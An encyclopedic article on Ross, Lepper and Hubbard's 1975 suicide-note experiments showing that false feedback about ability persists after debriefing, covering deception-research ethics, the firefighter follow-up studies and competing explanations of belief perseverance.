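# Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's 1975 debriefing experiments on belief perseverance

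## Deception experiments and debriefing before 1975

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard reported two experiments on what people believe about an ability after learning that the evidence for it was false. Participants received invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenter then told them that the scores had nothing to do with their answers. Their opinions of their own ability still leaned towards the scores, as did observers' opinions of it. Psychologists remember the work as a classic demonstration that people can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. They also remember it because the explanation that failed to undo the belief was the kind researchers relied on to undo the effects of deceiving participants.

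A deception experiment misleads participants about its purpose or about the information they receive, often information about themselves. To study the effects of failure, for example, a researcher may tell randomly chosen participants that they did badly on a test and tell the others that they did well, regardless of how they actually did. Such scores are called false feedback. People who really fail a test probably differ in other ways from those who pass, but when the scores are assigned at random, a later difference between the groups can reasonably be attributed to the feedback. The drawback is that some participants believe something untrue, and perhaps unpleasant, about themselves during the experiment.

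Debriefing is meant to address the effects of deception. After the study, the experimenter tells participants what the procedure involved and which information was false. In the simplest version, called outcome debriefing, participants learn only that the feedback was false and that the experimenter had fixed it in advance.

Whether debriefing should work depends on attribution, the psychological term for inferring the cause of an outcome. A student with a high score may credit talent, an easy test or luck. A debriefing offers another explanation, that the experimenter chose the score before the student answered anything. A student who accepts this no longer has reason to treat the score as a sign of talent, and should give up any opinion based on it. If the opinion persists anyway, psychologists call this belief perseverance.

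Researchers test for belief perseverance with the debriefing paradigm, in which they give participants false feedback, retract it completely and then measure what participants believe. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, distinguishes this from related research on misinformation, in which participants read a news report and the researcher later withdraws a single detail. Those participants can still reason from the rest of the report. In the debriefing paradigm, the experimenter retracts everything they said about the participant's performance, so a belief that persists is harder to justify.

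### How debriefing became the answer to deception

The term "debriefing" comes from the military. Royal Air Force officers in the Second World War used it for questioning pilots who had returned from missions, and American forces adopted it in Korea. By the Vietnam War it could also mean a session in which soldiers went over events together and cleared up confusion, which is closer to how psychologists came to use the word.

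Psychologists had no such obligation for a long time. The American Psychological Association (APA) had a committee on the treatment of research animals from 1925, but nothing comparable for people. In 1940, its committee on professional ethics, created in 1938, advised against adopting a formal code because it considered one premature. Revelations at the Nuremberg trials about experiments on human beings did much to change the committee's mind, and the APA published its first code in 1953. Under it, psychologists could expose people to emotional stress only if the problem was significant and they could not investigate it in any other way. While the APA was drafting the code, Calvin Hall had objected that "decent mature people do not need to be told how to conduct themselves."

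Schachter (1975) recounts in *The Impact of Full and Deceptive Disclosures on Anxiety and Affective Sensitivity* that in 1954 the psychologist W. Edgar Vinacke wondered whether the explanations experimenters gave after a deception really restored participants' self-respect and their trust in research. This was almost exactly the question that the 1975 experiments would take up, and Vinacke suggested that somebody study it. Little came of his suggestion for more than a decade, and it was a quarrel about one experiment that made debriefing a central topic of discussion.

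In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) ordered participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks in what they believed was a study of learning. The shocks were fake and the victim was working for the experimenter. Of the 40 participants, 26 obeyed until they had pressed the highest of 30 switches. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and some had seizures that began as nervous laughter. Milgram reported that he afterwards arranged a friendly reconciliation with the victim and tried to reduce the tension. He called this a "dehoax".

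In *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, Baumrind (1964) found Milgram's brief remarks about reducing tension unconvincing, given how extreme the participants' reactions had been, and thought lasting harm was a real possibility. She argued that participants have a right to expect some concern for their welfare from the psychologist they are dealing with. She added that volunteers arrive in an attitude of trust and obedience, which makes the laboratory a poor place to study obedience.

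According to Miketta, Milgram's published reply of 1964 contains the first use of the word "debriefing" in the psychological literature. Milgram answered the scientific criticism by arguing that the participants' trust was what made the situation a fair model of obedience elsewhere. He had also not foreseen the result. The Open University notes in its teaching material that he had asked fellow professionals beforehand, and that they expected participants to refuse. He answered the ethical criticism by writing that the stress had passed quickly, that neither the debriefing nor a longer follow-up had found any injury, and that most participants felt fortunate to have taken part.

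This was the best-known early evidence that debriefing worked, and some readers found it sufficient. Kaufmann, writing in 1967, accepted that the participants' well-being was intact and thought the insight worth the stress. But Milgram had only asked people how they felt. He did not compare them with others who had gone through the same experiment without a debriefing, so nobody could tell how much of the recovery was due to the explanation and how much to the passage of time. Relieving distress is also different from correcting a false belief, since a participant might stop feeling upset about a bad score within the hour and still believe the score was about right.

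### Deception spreads, and debriefing becomes a duty

Meanwhile, deception was becoming common. Seeman found it in 23.8 per cent of the studies in the *Journal of Personality* in 1948 and in 43.9 per cent in 1963. Herbert Kelman, whose 1967 essay was probably the most thoughtful complaint about the trend, objected above all to researchers using deception routinely rather than as a last resort. In one set of studies he cited, false feedback led men looking at photographs of other men to believe that they were homosexually aroused. In another, participants took a drug that briefly stopped their breathing, believing that it was connected with a possible treatment for alcoholism. Kelman did not call for a ban, however. In a passage reproduced in *Deception in Experiments*, he granted that many significant problems could probably not be studied any other way with the methods then available.

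The alternatives to deception looked weak. Some psychologists proposed telling participants the truth and asking them to act as if they did not know it. Freedman (1969) and Miller (1972) reviewed the results and were pessimistic, partly because acted behaviour is not the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Resnick and Schwartz (1973) tested full disclosure in a standard verbal conditioning experiment, in which the experimenter rewards certain kinds of statement to see whether participants will produce more of them. Participants given the usual vague instructions produced more, while those told the whole plan in advance, including the schedule of rewards, produced fewer. Schachter objected, with some justice, that Resnick and Schwartz had disclosed far more than any ethical code required and so had created the suspicion they then observed. Even so, the result helps explain why researchers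 who depended on deception preferred to tell participants the truth afterwards.

The APA wrote that preference into its rules in 1973, in the first code specifically for research on human participants. Investigators were to be open and honest. If the method made deception necessary, they had to make sure the participant understood why and restore the quality of their relationship with the participant. After collecting the data, they had to explain the study fully and "remove any misconceptions that may have arisen". If the procedure might have undesirable consequences, investigators were responsible for detecting and removing or correcting them, including long-term after-effects.

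Under the APA's wording, an investigator who announced that the feedback was false had not met the duty unless the misconception was gone. At the time, hardly anyone had checked whether a debriefing could remove such misconceptions.

Some psychologists did not want debriefing to be a duty. Gergen argued in 1973 that the APA should first find out whether deception did any harm, and suspected that participants did not much care. Researchers also worried that participants who learned about one deception might tell classmates or expect another deception next time. Philip Zimbardo had openly stated in 1965 that he did not debrief the people he had misled, because his university had no honour code and he wanted to preserve the supply of unsuspecting participants. By contrast, Aronson and Carlsmith wrote in their chapter for the 1968 *Handbook of Social Psychology* that a debriefing should ideally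 take longer than the experiment.

Researchers' actual practice is harder to establish because the surveys cover only what they published. Menges reviewed nearly 1,000 articles from APA journals of 1971 and found deception in 17 per cent of them, and in 40.3 per cent of those in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where the 1975 experiments would appear. Only 10 per cent of the studies included a report of a debriefing. McNamara and Woods looked at the same journal for 1971 to 1974 and found deception in 57 per cent of studies and debriefing in 32 per cent. Even if all those debriefings followed a deception, more than two in five of the deception studies were published with no mention of debriefing. Some authors may have debriefed their participants but not thought it worth mentioning.

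Debriefing was becoming more common, though. Ullman and Jackson found it in 19 per cent of articles from 1966 and 47 per cent of those from 1980 in the same journal. Students would have learned little from their textbooks about how to do it. Adair and colleagues examined experimental psychology textbooks from 1970 to 1975 and found that 28 per cent mentioned debriefing, and that the average space given to it was a line and a half.

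### The first tests of whether it worked

In *Effectiveness of debriefing following deception experiments* (1967), Walster, Berscheid, Abrahams and Aronson observed that most experimenters seemed convinced that a thorough debriefing would succeed in "returning the subject to his preexperimental state". To test this, they gave participants false feedback about how sociable they were, told them afterwards that it was false, and then had them rate their own sociability. The retraction did not fully cancel the feedback's effect. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, place the study among early work in which standard debriefings generally failed to correct completely for the experimenter's manipulation.

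That finding was awkward for the profession, but its cause was open to argument. Everyone already has years of evidence about their own sociability. A student who is told that she is unsociable may accurately remember standing in a corner at a party. After the experimenter retracts the feedback, she still has that memory, and she might reasonably rate herself a little lower than she did that morning. An ability that participants had never had occasion to judge would provide a better test of whether a belief can survive without such support.

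Silverman, Shulman and Wiesenthal found a different kind of lasting effect in 1970. They put inexperienced participants through an experiment either with or without deception, debriefed those they had deceived, and then gave everyone a further set of measures. The two groups differed on all of them. Participants from the deception experiment seemed more alert to hidden motives and more anxious about evaluation, and they tried harder to appear strong and stable. Greenspan and Loftus also count this as evidence against the standard debriefing. It bears less directly on false beliefs than the 1967 study does, because these participants had learned something true, that psychologists sometimes deceive participants, and they may even have learned it from the debriefing.

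Participants' wariness also matters because debriefing requires them to trust an experimenter who has just admitted lying to them. Seeman pointed out in 1969 that participants might be unsure when the deception had taken place and find it hard to separate the true parts of the encounter from the false. Suspicion was fairly common even before experimenters admitted the deception. In 1967, Stricker and colleagues tested 190 paid high school volunteers, expecting them to be more naive than college students, and found that many had guessed that the study was about whether other people's answers would sway their own.

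A participant who still believes a false score after the debriefing may not believe the debriefing. She may suspect that the experimenter is being kind about a poor result, or that the retraction is another trick. In that case her reasoning is not puzzling, and a more persuasive experimenter could correct her belief. It would be much stranger if she accepted that the score was no evidence of her ability and still thought she was bad at the task. Ross and colleagues asked whether an impression can persist after a person accepts that the evidence for it was false.

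## The two experiments of 1975

Almost nobody has had reason to judge how well they can tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, which made the task a better choice than sociability, which Walster and colleagues had studied. But participants could still draw on some older memories. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) recall in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that the experimenters had presented the task as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. Most people have views about how sensitive they are, and a participant with a low score could remember a time she misread a friend.

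### The first experiment

Ross and colleagues report that 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates took part in the two experiments. The first had 60 participants, according to KevinMD's *The power of first impressions* (2023), an extract from a book in which the attorney Anne Bremner and the psychiatrist Doug Bremner quote the original paper. The high school students were therefore in the first experiment and the undergraduates in the second.

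According to KevinMD, the participants had answered a newspaper advertisement offering two dollars for taking part in an "experiment in decision-making". The experimenter gave each participant 25 cards bearing suicide notes, asked her to work out which notes were real, and mentioned that the average score was about 16. After each card, the experimenter told her whether she was right. She kept her own tally, so she had little reason to question the total. The researchers had decided the results beforehand and randomly assigned each participant to finish with 24 correct (success), 17 (average) or 10 (failure).

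Scores of 24 and 10 were both strong signals, but 24 was much the stronger. Someone guessing between two answers each time would average 12.5 out of 25 and have less than one chance in a million of reaching 24, so a genuine 24 would be overwhelming evidence of some ability. A genuine 10 would mean much less, because about one guesser in five does that badly or worse. Participants presumably did not work this out, and a 10 looked poor beside the average of 16 they had been given.

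The experimenter then left the room for a few minutes, which gave each participant time to think about how she had done. When he returned, he explained that chance had determined her score and stressed that it had nothing to do with her answers. He showed her the schedule that had assigned her group and score before she arrived. He continued only after she had explicitly acknowledged that she understood.

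This was a thorough outcome debriefing. Many experimenters of the period would have said only a sentence or two, and this one could probably have told the participant little more about her score.

The experimenter told her the truth about the score but lied about the purpose of the study. He said the deception had been necessary because the study concerned the effects of success and failure on physiological measures. The researchers wanted to know whether the score would go on influencing her after he had retracted it, and a participant who knew that might have answered more guardedly. Greenspan and Loftus cite a warning by Holmes, published in 1976, that participants who have just learned of one deception may take the debriefing as preparation for another, which it was in this experiment.

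The measurement itself looked like an afterthought. The experimenter said that he was going to fetch the two dollars and asked the participant to fill in a questionnaire while he was gone. KevinMD lists three questions:

- How many answers did she think she had actually got right?
- How many would the average student have got right?
- How many would she get right if she took the test again?

Anderson and colleagues add that participants also rated their own abilities.

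The first question is the strictest test because it is about something that had already happened. The participant had classified some number of notes correctly, and she had just learned that the only score she had been given was invented. Her estimate for the average student helps in interpreting her other answers. If she thought that she and the average student had both scored 20, she would be treating the task as easy, but if she put herself at 20 and the average student at 16, she would be claiming a talent for it. Her prediction for a second attempt shows whether she expected the talent, or the lack of it, to last.

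KevinMD reports that the higher the false score the experimenter had assigned, the higher the score participants still predicted for another attempt. Participants in the success group thought they were better than average, and those in the failure group thought they were worse. In a passage KevinMD quotes, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard write that participants judged their performance and abilities "as if these test results still possessed some validity".

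The experiment showed that some of the feedback's influence survived the debriefing, though the debriefing may have removed much of it. KevinMD's summary, that participants basically still believed their scores, is a stronger claim. A participant assigned a score of 24 who later put her true score at 18 would have moved most of the way from the false score to the stated average, but would still have contributed to the effect.

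### Why the groups should have agreed

No individual participant could be shown to have made a mistake. Someone who estimated that she had got 18 right might really have got 18 right, and she had some basis for her estimate, since she had read the notes and had probably found some choices easier than others. The case for belief perseverance therefore depends on comparing groups, which is valid because the experimenters assigned the scores at random.

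Suppose that, with no feedback at all, a participant would have estimated her score at *b*. After the debriefing she gives an estimate of *b* + *s*, where *s* is whatever the discredited score still adds or takes away. Nobody can separate *b* from *s* in one person. But random assignment makes the average *b* about the same in the success group as in the failure group, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's average estimate from the other's:

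average estimate after success − average estimate after failure = average *s* after success − average *s* after failure, plus chance.

If the debriefing had worked completely, *s* would be zero for everyone and the groups would differ only by chance. If the 60 participants were divided evenly, there were 20 in each group. If they had all guessed blindly, the average true scores of any two groups would usually have differed by no more than about one answer.

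Anderson and colleagues explain why the debriefing paradigm is a better test than ordinary stubbornness. If someone rebuts a friend's argument about capital punishment and the friend's view barely changes, we can say only that it should have changed somewhat. The friend may have other reasons, and nobody knows how much weight the rebutted one carried. The standard is much clearer when a person accepts that all the evidence behind a belief, or behind a change in belief, was worthless. Most people would then agree that the belief should return to what it was before, so the success and failure groups should no longer differ in their beliefs.

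The argument depends on participants having accepted the debriefing, and Anderson and colleagues state that participants understood and accepted it. Their explicit acknowledgement is weaker evidence of this than it may seem, since a teenager paid by a Stanford researcher is unlikely to tell him that she does not believe him. The schedule is more persuasive because participants could look at it themselves and did not have to rely only on the word of a man who had just admitted to misleading them.

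Random assignment also leaves a small gap in the argument. It equalises what participants brought to the task, but not the effects of the feedback they received after each card. A participant who was repeatedly told she was wrong may have become discouraged and read the later notes carelessly. In that case, the failure group really would have done worse and would have been right to think so. Discouragement probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the difference between the groups should then have survived any debriefing, and in the second experiment one kind of debriefing largely removed it.

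### The second experiment

The second experiment added observers and a different kind of debriefing. Some participants, called actors, did the task and received false feedback about their success or failure. Others, called observers, watched an actor at work, saw her results and overheard what the experimenter told her afterwards. Both groups then judged the actor's performance and ability.

Observers made the test more informative because they had less at stake. An actor might hold on to a high score because it flattered her, or dwell on a low one because it hurt. An observer had no such reason to care how well a stranger judged suicide notes. She also didn't know which choices had felt easy to the actor, so she had even less to go on once the experimenter withdrew the score.

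Greenspan and Loftus describe three debriefing conditions:

- With no debriefing, the false feedback stood uncorrected when participants answered the questions.
- In the outcome debriefing, the experimenter retracted the feedback much as in the first experiment.
- In the process debriefing, the experimenter also discussed belief perseverance itself. As KevinMD recounts it, participants learned that the real purpose of the study was to see how well impressions survive after someone corrects the information behind them.

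The condition without a debriefing shows how strongly the feedback influenced people when nobody retracted it. Comparing it with the outcome debriefing shows whether an explanation helps at all, but not whether it helps enough. Accounts differ slightly on how the participants were divided. In a one-sentence summary, Anderson and colleagues write that half of them received a thorough debriefing, which does not fit a division into three equal groups.

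The groups were probably small. If each actor had one observer, the 144 undergraduates would have formed 72 pairs, and dividing them evenly among two kinds of feedback and three kinds of debriefing would leave 12 pairs in each combination. That is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure its size precisely.

Ross and colleagues report "substantial" perseverance in both actors and observers after the outcome debriefing. Participants first told that the actor had succeeded still thought more highly of the actor's ability than those told that the actor had failed. This repeated the first experiment's main finding, now with older participants, and the observers' results extended it to judgments of another person. The observers' results also make it difficult to explain the whole effect by vanity or hurt feelings.

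Process debriefing worked much better with the actors than a complete explanation of the score alone. Ross and colleagues report that it "generally proved sufficient to eliminate erroneous self-perceptions", though "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The actors seem to have also needed to know that an impression can outlast the evidence for it, and that this might be happening to them.

The claim covers only *self*-perceptions. In the passage quoted by KevinMD, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard write that process debriefing influenced observers "less dramatically", and that observers' estimates of how the actor had originally done "continued to show clear perseverance effects". Observers who had watched an actor seem to fail, then heard that the failure was invented and that people tend to go on believing such things, still tended to think the actor had done rather badly. This finding concerns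 the actor's original performance and may not apply to every judgment that observers made.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the observers only overheard the warning, which the experimenter addressed to the actor. It was about the impressions the actor might have formed of herself, and an observer could easily have missed that it applied equally to her own opinion of the actor. This is a guess, and Ross, Lepper and Hubbard had a broader account of why impressions survive, based on how people explain outcomes to themselves.

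Another possibility is that process debriefing changed what actors wrote more than what they believed. An actor who had just heard that the researchers were studying whether people cling to false scores could have moved her estimate back towards the average to avoid looking foolish, without changing her mind. The observers' results count somewhat against this, since they heard the same explanation and could have made the same adjustment. But the explanation put less pressure on them, for the same reason that they may have learned less from it, so the comparison is inconclusive.

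Popular accounts tend to describe the observers and leave out the actors. An article on KevinMD compares the result to watching someone lose at poker, learning that the deck was stacked, and still thinking she is a bad player, which is a fair description of what observers did. The article then concludes that the first impression matters most and that jurors who make up their minds during the opening statement will almost never change them. Neither experiment supports these conclusions. Participants received one set of feedback followed by a retraction, so the researchers could not compare the influence of a first impression with that of a second. Actors who received process debriefing also largely changed their minds after a short conversation.

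### How far the results reach

All the participants were female high school or university students, and all worked on the same unusual task. Nothing about the result suggests that it is limited to young women, but the 1975 data cannot rule that out. The task is less of a concern, because Anderson and colleagues mention two further experiments involving Lepper and Ross in which false impressions of other abilities, persuasiveness in one and logical reasoning in the other, also persisted after the evidence for them was discredited. Those experiments used more applied settings and more natural ways of discrediting the evidence.

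Timing is a more serious limitation. In the first experiment, participants answered the questions within minutes of the debriefing, while the experimenter was out of the room getting their money. The impression might have faded by the evening, once they had absorbed what he told them. It might also have grown stronger, if they remembered doing badly at something and gradually forgot the explanation. Either possibility should concern an experimenter who wants to know whether participants go home with a false belief, but a lasting belief does much more harm.

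Even a brief effect was awkward for researchers who used deception. The experimenter in 1975 had told participants the truth about their scores, shown them the paperwork and obtained their agreement, but they still left the conversation with a misconception about their own ability. His debriefing therefore fell short of the standard that the American Psychological Association had set in 1973.

Ross and colleagues discussed how to conduct deception research ethically in light of this, and their results suggest that process debriefing is the better practice. It takes a few extra minutes, and it worked for most of the participants who had received the feedback. It is less reassuring about others who were present. A classmate who watched a participant fail may go on thinking less of her even after her view of herself has recovered, and an experimenter who debriefs only the participant will not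 find out.

Lepper and Ross followed this practice in their later work with Anderson. In the first of their 1980 experiments, on whether a taste for risk makes a good firefighter, participants received a written debriefing about the fictitious evidence and then answered questions about their beliefs. Before participants left, Anderson and colleagues checked whether they had been suspicious and explained the study's procedures and purposes, and the mental processes that might sustain an unfounded belief.

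## Competing explanations of why the impressions survived

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard traced the effect to the few minutes between the score and its retraction, when participants had a result to explain and no reason yet to ignore it. They proposed that a striking result makes people look for a cause, and that the cause they find can still seem true after they learn the result was false. Anderson and colleagues set out this attributional explanation more fully in 1980.

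A participant who has just been told she scored 10 out of 25 might wonder why, decide that she isn't very perceptive about people, and remember a classmate whose unhappiness she failed to notice. The memory is genuine and predates the experiment. When the experimenter tells her that he fixed the score in advance, she believes him and stops treating the score as evidence. But he has given her no reason to discard the memory, or the opinion of herself that it now supports. When she then has to say how well she did, she draws on what she knows about herself, and the false score has influenced which of it comes to mind. A participant told she scored 24 goes through the same steps with more flattering memories.

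Anderson and colleagues compare this to a scientist who works out why early humans might have settled in a region where fossils were found. If the fossils prove worthless, the reasons for settling there, such as a reliable river, still seem good.

The account also requires that the participant does not look for reasons for the opposite result after the retraction. If she asked herself why someone like her might have scored 24, she would probably find some answers. Anderson and colleagues assume that people rarely do this, because they try to explain only what is noticeable or unexpected, and the retraction gives them no opposite result to explain.

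None of these steps is unreasonable. Anderson and colleagues accept that bad evidence can draw someone's attention to good evidence she had overlooked, and that she may be right to keep what she has learned. But the experimenter's random choice of score determines which good evidence she notices. If the same woman would have left with a high opinion of her ability after a score of 24 and a low opinion after a score of 10, at least one of those opinions would have been wrong.

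### Testing the role of explanation

If explaining an event is enough to make it seem likely, it should do so even when there was never any evidence for the event. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz tested this in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977). According to Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995), participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a particular event, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in the patient's life. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made it seem more likely to them.

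Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, offered a simpler interpretation. People may judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, and explaining an event involves picturing it. In one of Carroll's experiments, run with 97 undergraduates before the presidential election, participants imagined Jimmy Carter winning. According to Miketta, imagining an outcome had as much effect as explaining it. On this view, the false score in the 1975 experiments influenced participants because it was recent and easy to recall, whether or not they had explained it. But nobody in the election experiment retracted anything, so it shows only that imagining an outcome can raise expectations of it.

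In 1979, Fleming and Arrowood interfered with some participants' thinking about false feedback by having them count backwards from 200 in threes between the feedback and its retraction. Miketta reports that these participants showed less perseverance than those who were not distracted. Asking participants to explain their performance produced more perseverance than giving them time to think about it, and participants who came up with more reasons kept more of the discredited impression. The attribution account predicts these results, although counting may also have made the score itself less memorable.

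Anderson and colleagues extended the question to a belief unrelated to the participants' own abilities. In their first experiment, Stanford undergraduates read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including how each had chosen between a risky and a cautious option in five dilemmas. The successful man chose the risky options in one version and the cautious options in the other. Participants then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found between risk-taking and success. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker often described him facing the fire while his timid colleague stood by. Those who had read the opposite version described a successful firefighter who weighed the danger sensibly and an unsuccessful one who rushed in and endangered everyone.

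Two thirds of these participants then read that the experimenters had invented key parts of the evidence, had chosen at random which conclusion it supported and did not know the true relationship. The researchers measured belief by asking participants what percentage of successful firefighters' choices would be risky, and subtracting the figure they gave for unsuccessful ones. Without a debriefing, this difference averaged 51.8 points among those who had read that risk-takers succeed and −14.2 among those who had read the reverse, a gap of 66 points. After the debriefing, the averages were 36.0 and −1.3, a gap of 37.3 points.

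Anderson and colleagues overstated their result when they wrote that the theories had survived "virtually intact", because this gap shrank by more than two fifths. The reduction was not statistically significant on an index combining their three measures, but with only ten people in each group that received no debriefing, a real reduction could easily have gone undetected. A control group that read no case studies averaged 25.5, so people already tended to think that risk-takers made better firefighters. Compared with that average, the case studies that contradicted this expectation had the larger lasting effect on this measure.

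The second experiment, which analyzed answers from 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. The researchers now told debriefed participants that the case studies were entirely fictitious. Some of these participants had written an explanation before the debriefing and others had not. A third group wrote nothing and was not debriefed. The table gives the difference between the average answers of participants who had read that risk-takers succeed and those who had read the opposite. The difference would be close to zero if the debriefing had worked completely.

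| What participants judged | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing after writing an explanation | Debriefing, no explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky choices by successful minus unsuccessful firefighters (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same difference for five new dilemmas (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Success of four new trainees (scored from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

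The debriefing clearly helped this time, but less when participants had written an explanation. Anderson and colleagues combined the three measures and found that the effect of writing was statistically significant (F(1, 54) = 7.86). Writing was not necessary for the belief to survive, though, because almost half the original gap remained on the first two measures among participants who wrote nothing. Their small gap on the third could have been due to chance. These participants may have explained the relationship to themselves without being asked, but the experiment could not show that they had.

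It also left out a group that wrote an explanation but received no debriefing. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether writing made the belief harder to remove or only made it stronger before the debriefing. Either would support the idea that explanations matter, but only the first would show that they protect a belief against retraction.

The interviews at the end are some of the most useful evidence in the article. Participants could describe the debriefing accurately, and none said they suspected it was untrue. They thought the case studies had happened to illustrate the correct relationship, so it seemed largely irrelevant to them that the cases were fictitious. One participant, who had read that risk-takers succeed, warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

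### When more explaining did not help

Attempts to strengthen the effect had mixed results. In the first firefighter experiment, some participants misunderstood the writing task and only restated how the two case studies fitted the relationship. Anderson and colleagues found that those who gave a general reason for the relationship held on to the theory more firmly after the debriefing. Those who only restated the cases had spent as much time on the material, which counts against the idea that making a belief more vivid is enough to preserve it. In the second experiment, where only half as many debriefed participants had written explanations, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

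Miketta describes experiments by Davies (1997) in which participants who generated their own explanations for an outcome showed more perseverance than those who read ready-made ones, even when other people had rated the ready-made ones as especially convincing. This suggests that perseverance depends on more than the content of an explanation.

Nestler (2010), in *Belief Perseverance*, found that asking for more reasons could even remove the effect. In the first of two experiments, participants had to list either many or few reasons for a reported outcome. After the debriefing, those who had to list many rated the outcome as less likely than those who had to list few, and showed no belief perseverance. In the second, participants listed reasons for an alternative outcome. Those who had to list many then believed more strongly in the original outcome than did those who had to list few or those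 in a standard perseverance condition.

Nestler attributes both results to how easily reasons come to mind. Someone who struggles to find a tenth reason may take the difficulty as a sign that the case is weak, despite having already found nine. This explanation can be reconciled with Fleming and Arrowood's finding that participants with more reasons showed more perseverance. People who produce many reasons unprompted probably find it easy, whereas people asked for a set number may not. Nestler's results rule out a simple version of the attribution account, in which each additional reason makes the belief harder to remove, but they do not rule out the account as a whole.

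### Warning people before the task

In all the false-feedback experiments described so far, participants believed their scores for a while. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff removed that stage in *The Transparency of Denial* (1985). They debriefed some actors in the usual way after the task, but told others before the task that the feedback would be false. The forewarned actors then received the feedback anyway. They never had good reason to believe it, and so had no false impression for a later debriefing to correct.

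When the researchers asked the actors how many answers they had really got right, those given success feedback still made higher estimates than those given failure feedback, whether they had been forewarned or debriefed.

The forewarned actors never held the belief, yet their estimates looked much like those of people whose belief had persisted. This result counts against treating the estimates as a direct measure of belief perseverance.

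One plausible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it even when people know it is irrelevant. An actor who has repeatedly heard "wrong", and has little idea how she really did, may start from the low score and adjust upwards, but not far enough. According to Miketta's summary, researchers in McFarland's school of thought suggest that debriefed participants do something similar when they wonder about their actual score.

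Miketta also reports an objection based on Fleming and Arrowood's counting task. People normally rely more on anchors when they are distracted, so if anchoring explained perseverance, the task should have increased it, but the task reduced it. The timing weakens this objection, because participants counted before the retraction, when they might otherwise have been explaining their scores, and anchoring would mainly affect them later, when they had to produce an estimate.

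The forewarned actors' estimates of their scores followed the feedback, but their ratings of their ability did not. In the 1975 experiments, debriefed participants' ability ratings did follow the feedback. This suggests that an impression of ability depends on having taken the score seriously for a time, as the attribution account would predict. The evidence is not strong, since a rating scale may be less sensitive than an estimate of the number of correct answers.

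Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff's result therefore refutes the claim that discredited feedback can influence people's estimates only if they first believed it. It does not refute the claim that explanations sustain impressions of ability, and anchoring on a score cannot easily account for the firefighter experiments, in which writing an explanation made the debriefing less effective. But it does weaken the evidence from the 1975 measures. The question most open to anchoring was how many answers participants had actually got right, which had also seemed the strictest test. The same problem affects the results for observers who heard the process debriefing, because the perseverance that Ross, Lepper and Hubbard stressed for these observers was in estimates of the actor's original performance.

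### Motives and feelings

People may also keep a discredited belief because they want to. On this motivational account, they examine unwelcome information critically and accept welcome information with few questions. A participant pleased with a score of 24 has a reason to resist the retraction, but one who scored 10 should welcome the news that the score was invented. In the 1975 experiments, however, impressions of failure also survived, as did the observers' impressions.

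Kruglanski and Freund proposed a different motive in 1983, which Miketta describes as a wish to have been right. To accept the retraction, people must admit that the experimenter fooled them, and some may prefer to think poorly of their own ability. This motive can explain why impressions survived after failure feedback and among observers, since the experimenter had fooled the observers too. It is harder to reconcile with the forewarned actors' estimates, because nobody had fooled them, so they had no mistake to defend.

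Guenther and Alicke (2008) made a more modest case for motivation. The experimenters gave actors and observers false success or failure feedback about the actor's performance on a word-identification task, then discredited it. After success feedback, actors and observers persevered equally in their beliefs about the actor's ability. After failure feedback, actors rated the performance significantly higher than observers did, and so showed less perseverance. If actors simply thought better of themselves than observers did, they should have given higher ratings after success feedback as well.

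Guenther and Alicke concluded that the wish for a favourable self-image weakens perseverance when the discredited feedback is unflattering. They did not claim that this wish causes perseverance. Their result would be odd if it did, because the actors with the strongest motive to revise their beliefs revised them more. Something else must therefore explain why any of the failure impression remained.

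Sherman and Kim argued in 2002 that the impressions might have survived because of the feelings the false scores caused. Learning that a score was false does not change the fact that it once caused pleasure or embarrassment. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard had rejected emotional explanations because observers should not feel much about a stranger's score, but Sherman and Kim replied that observers might feel something. They supported their argument with experiments in which participants learned pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese symbols, then were told the true, neutral meanings. Participants could remember the corrections but still preferred the symbols that were first given pleasant meanings.

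These participants had no personal stake in the symbols, so the experiments answer the objection about observers reasonably well. But they measured liking rather than judgments of ability. A participant might feel vaguely uncomfortable about suicide notes after being falsely told she had failed, without thinking she is bad at judging them. Feelings also do little to explain why students who had written a general reason for a firefighter's success were harder to debrief than students who had only restated the facts.

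## Later tests of debriefing and wider uses of the findings

Intelligence analysts face a problem like the participants' when a trusted source turns out to be unreliable. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, applied research on discredited evidence to analysts' work. An analyst may rely on an informant's reports for months and then learn that the informant was under enemy control. Heuer observed that she can keep her old impressions by arguing that the reports were true anyway, or by doubting the news about the informant. Students in the firefighter experiments similarly decided that the fictitious cases happened to illustrate the truth. The analyst's argument is more reasonable, since an enemy may pass on real information to keep an informant credible. Heuer advised analysts to ask how their conclusion would change if a few critical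 pieces of evidence proved wrong.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman questioned whether it is always irrational to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In *Change in View* (1986), he imagined a student, Karen, who learns from an aptitude test that she has little talent for history. She had done well in a history course, so she concludes that the course must have been easy. Later she finds out that the scores belonged to someone else. Harman argued that people cannot keep track of their grounds for everything they believe, so Karen need not give up a belief merely because she can't say what supports it, though she should if she believes that her reasons for it were bad.

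On this view, a participant in 1975 was not irrational to keep her opinion of herself if she did not realise that it came from the false score. This defence is less convincing when the score is retracted only minutes after it is given, and even less so after a process debriefing, because the experimenter has told her where her opinion may have come from.

### Retracting one claim or all the evidence

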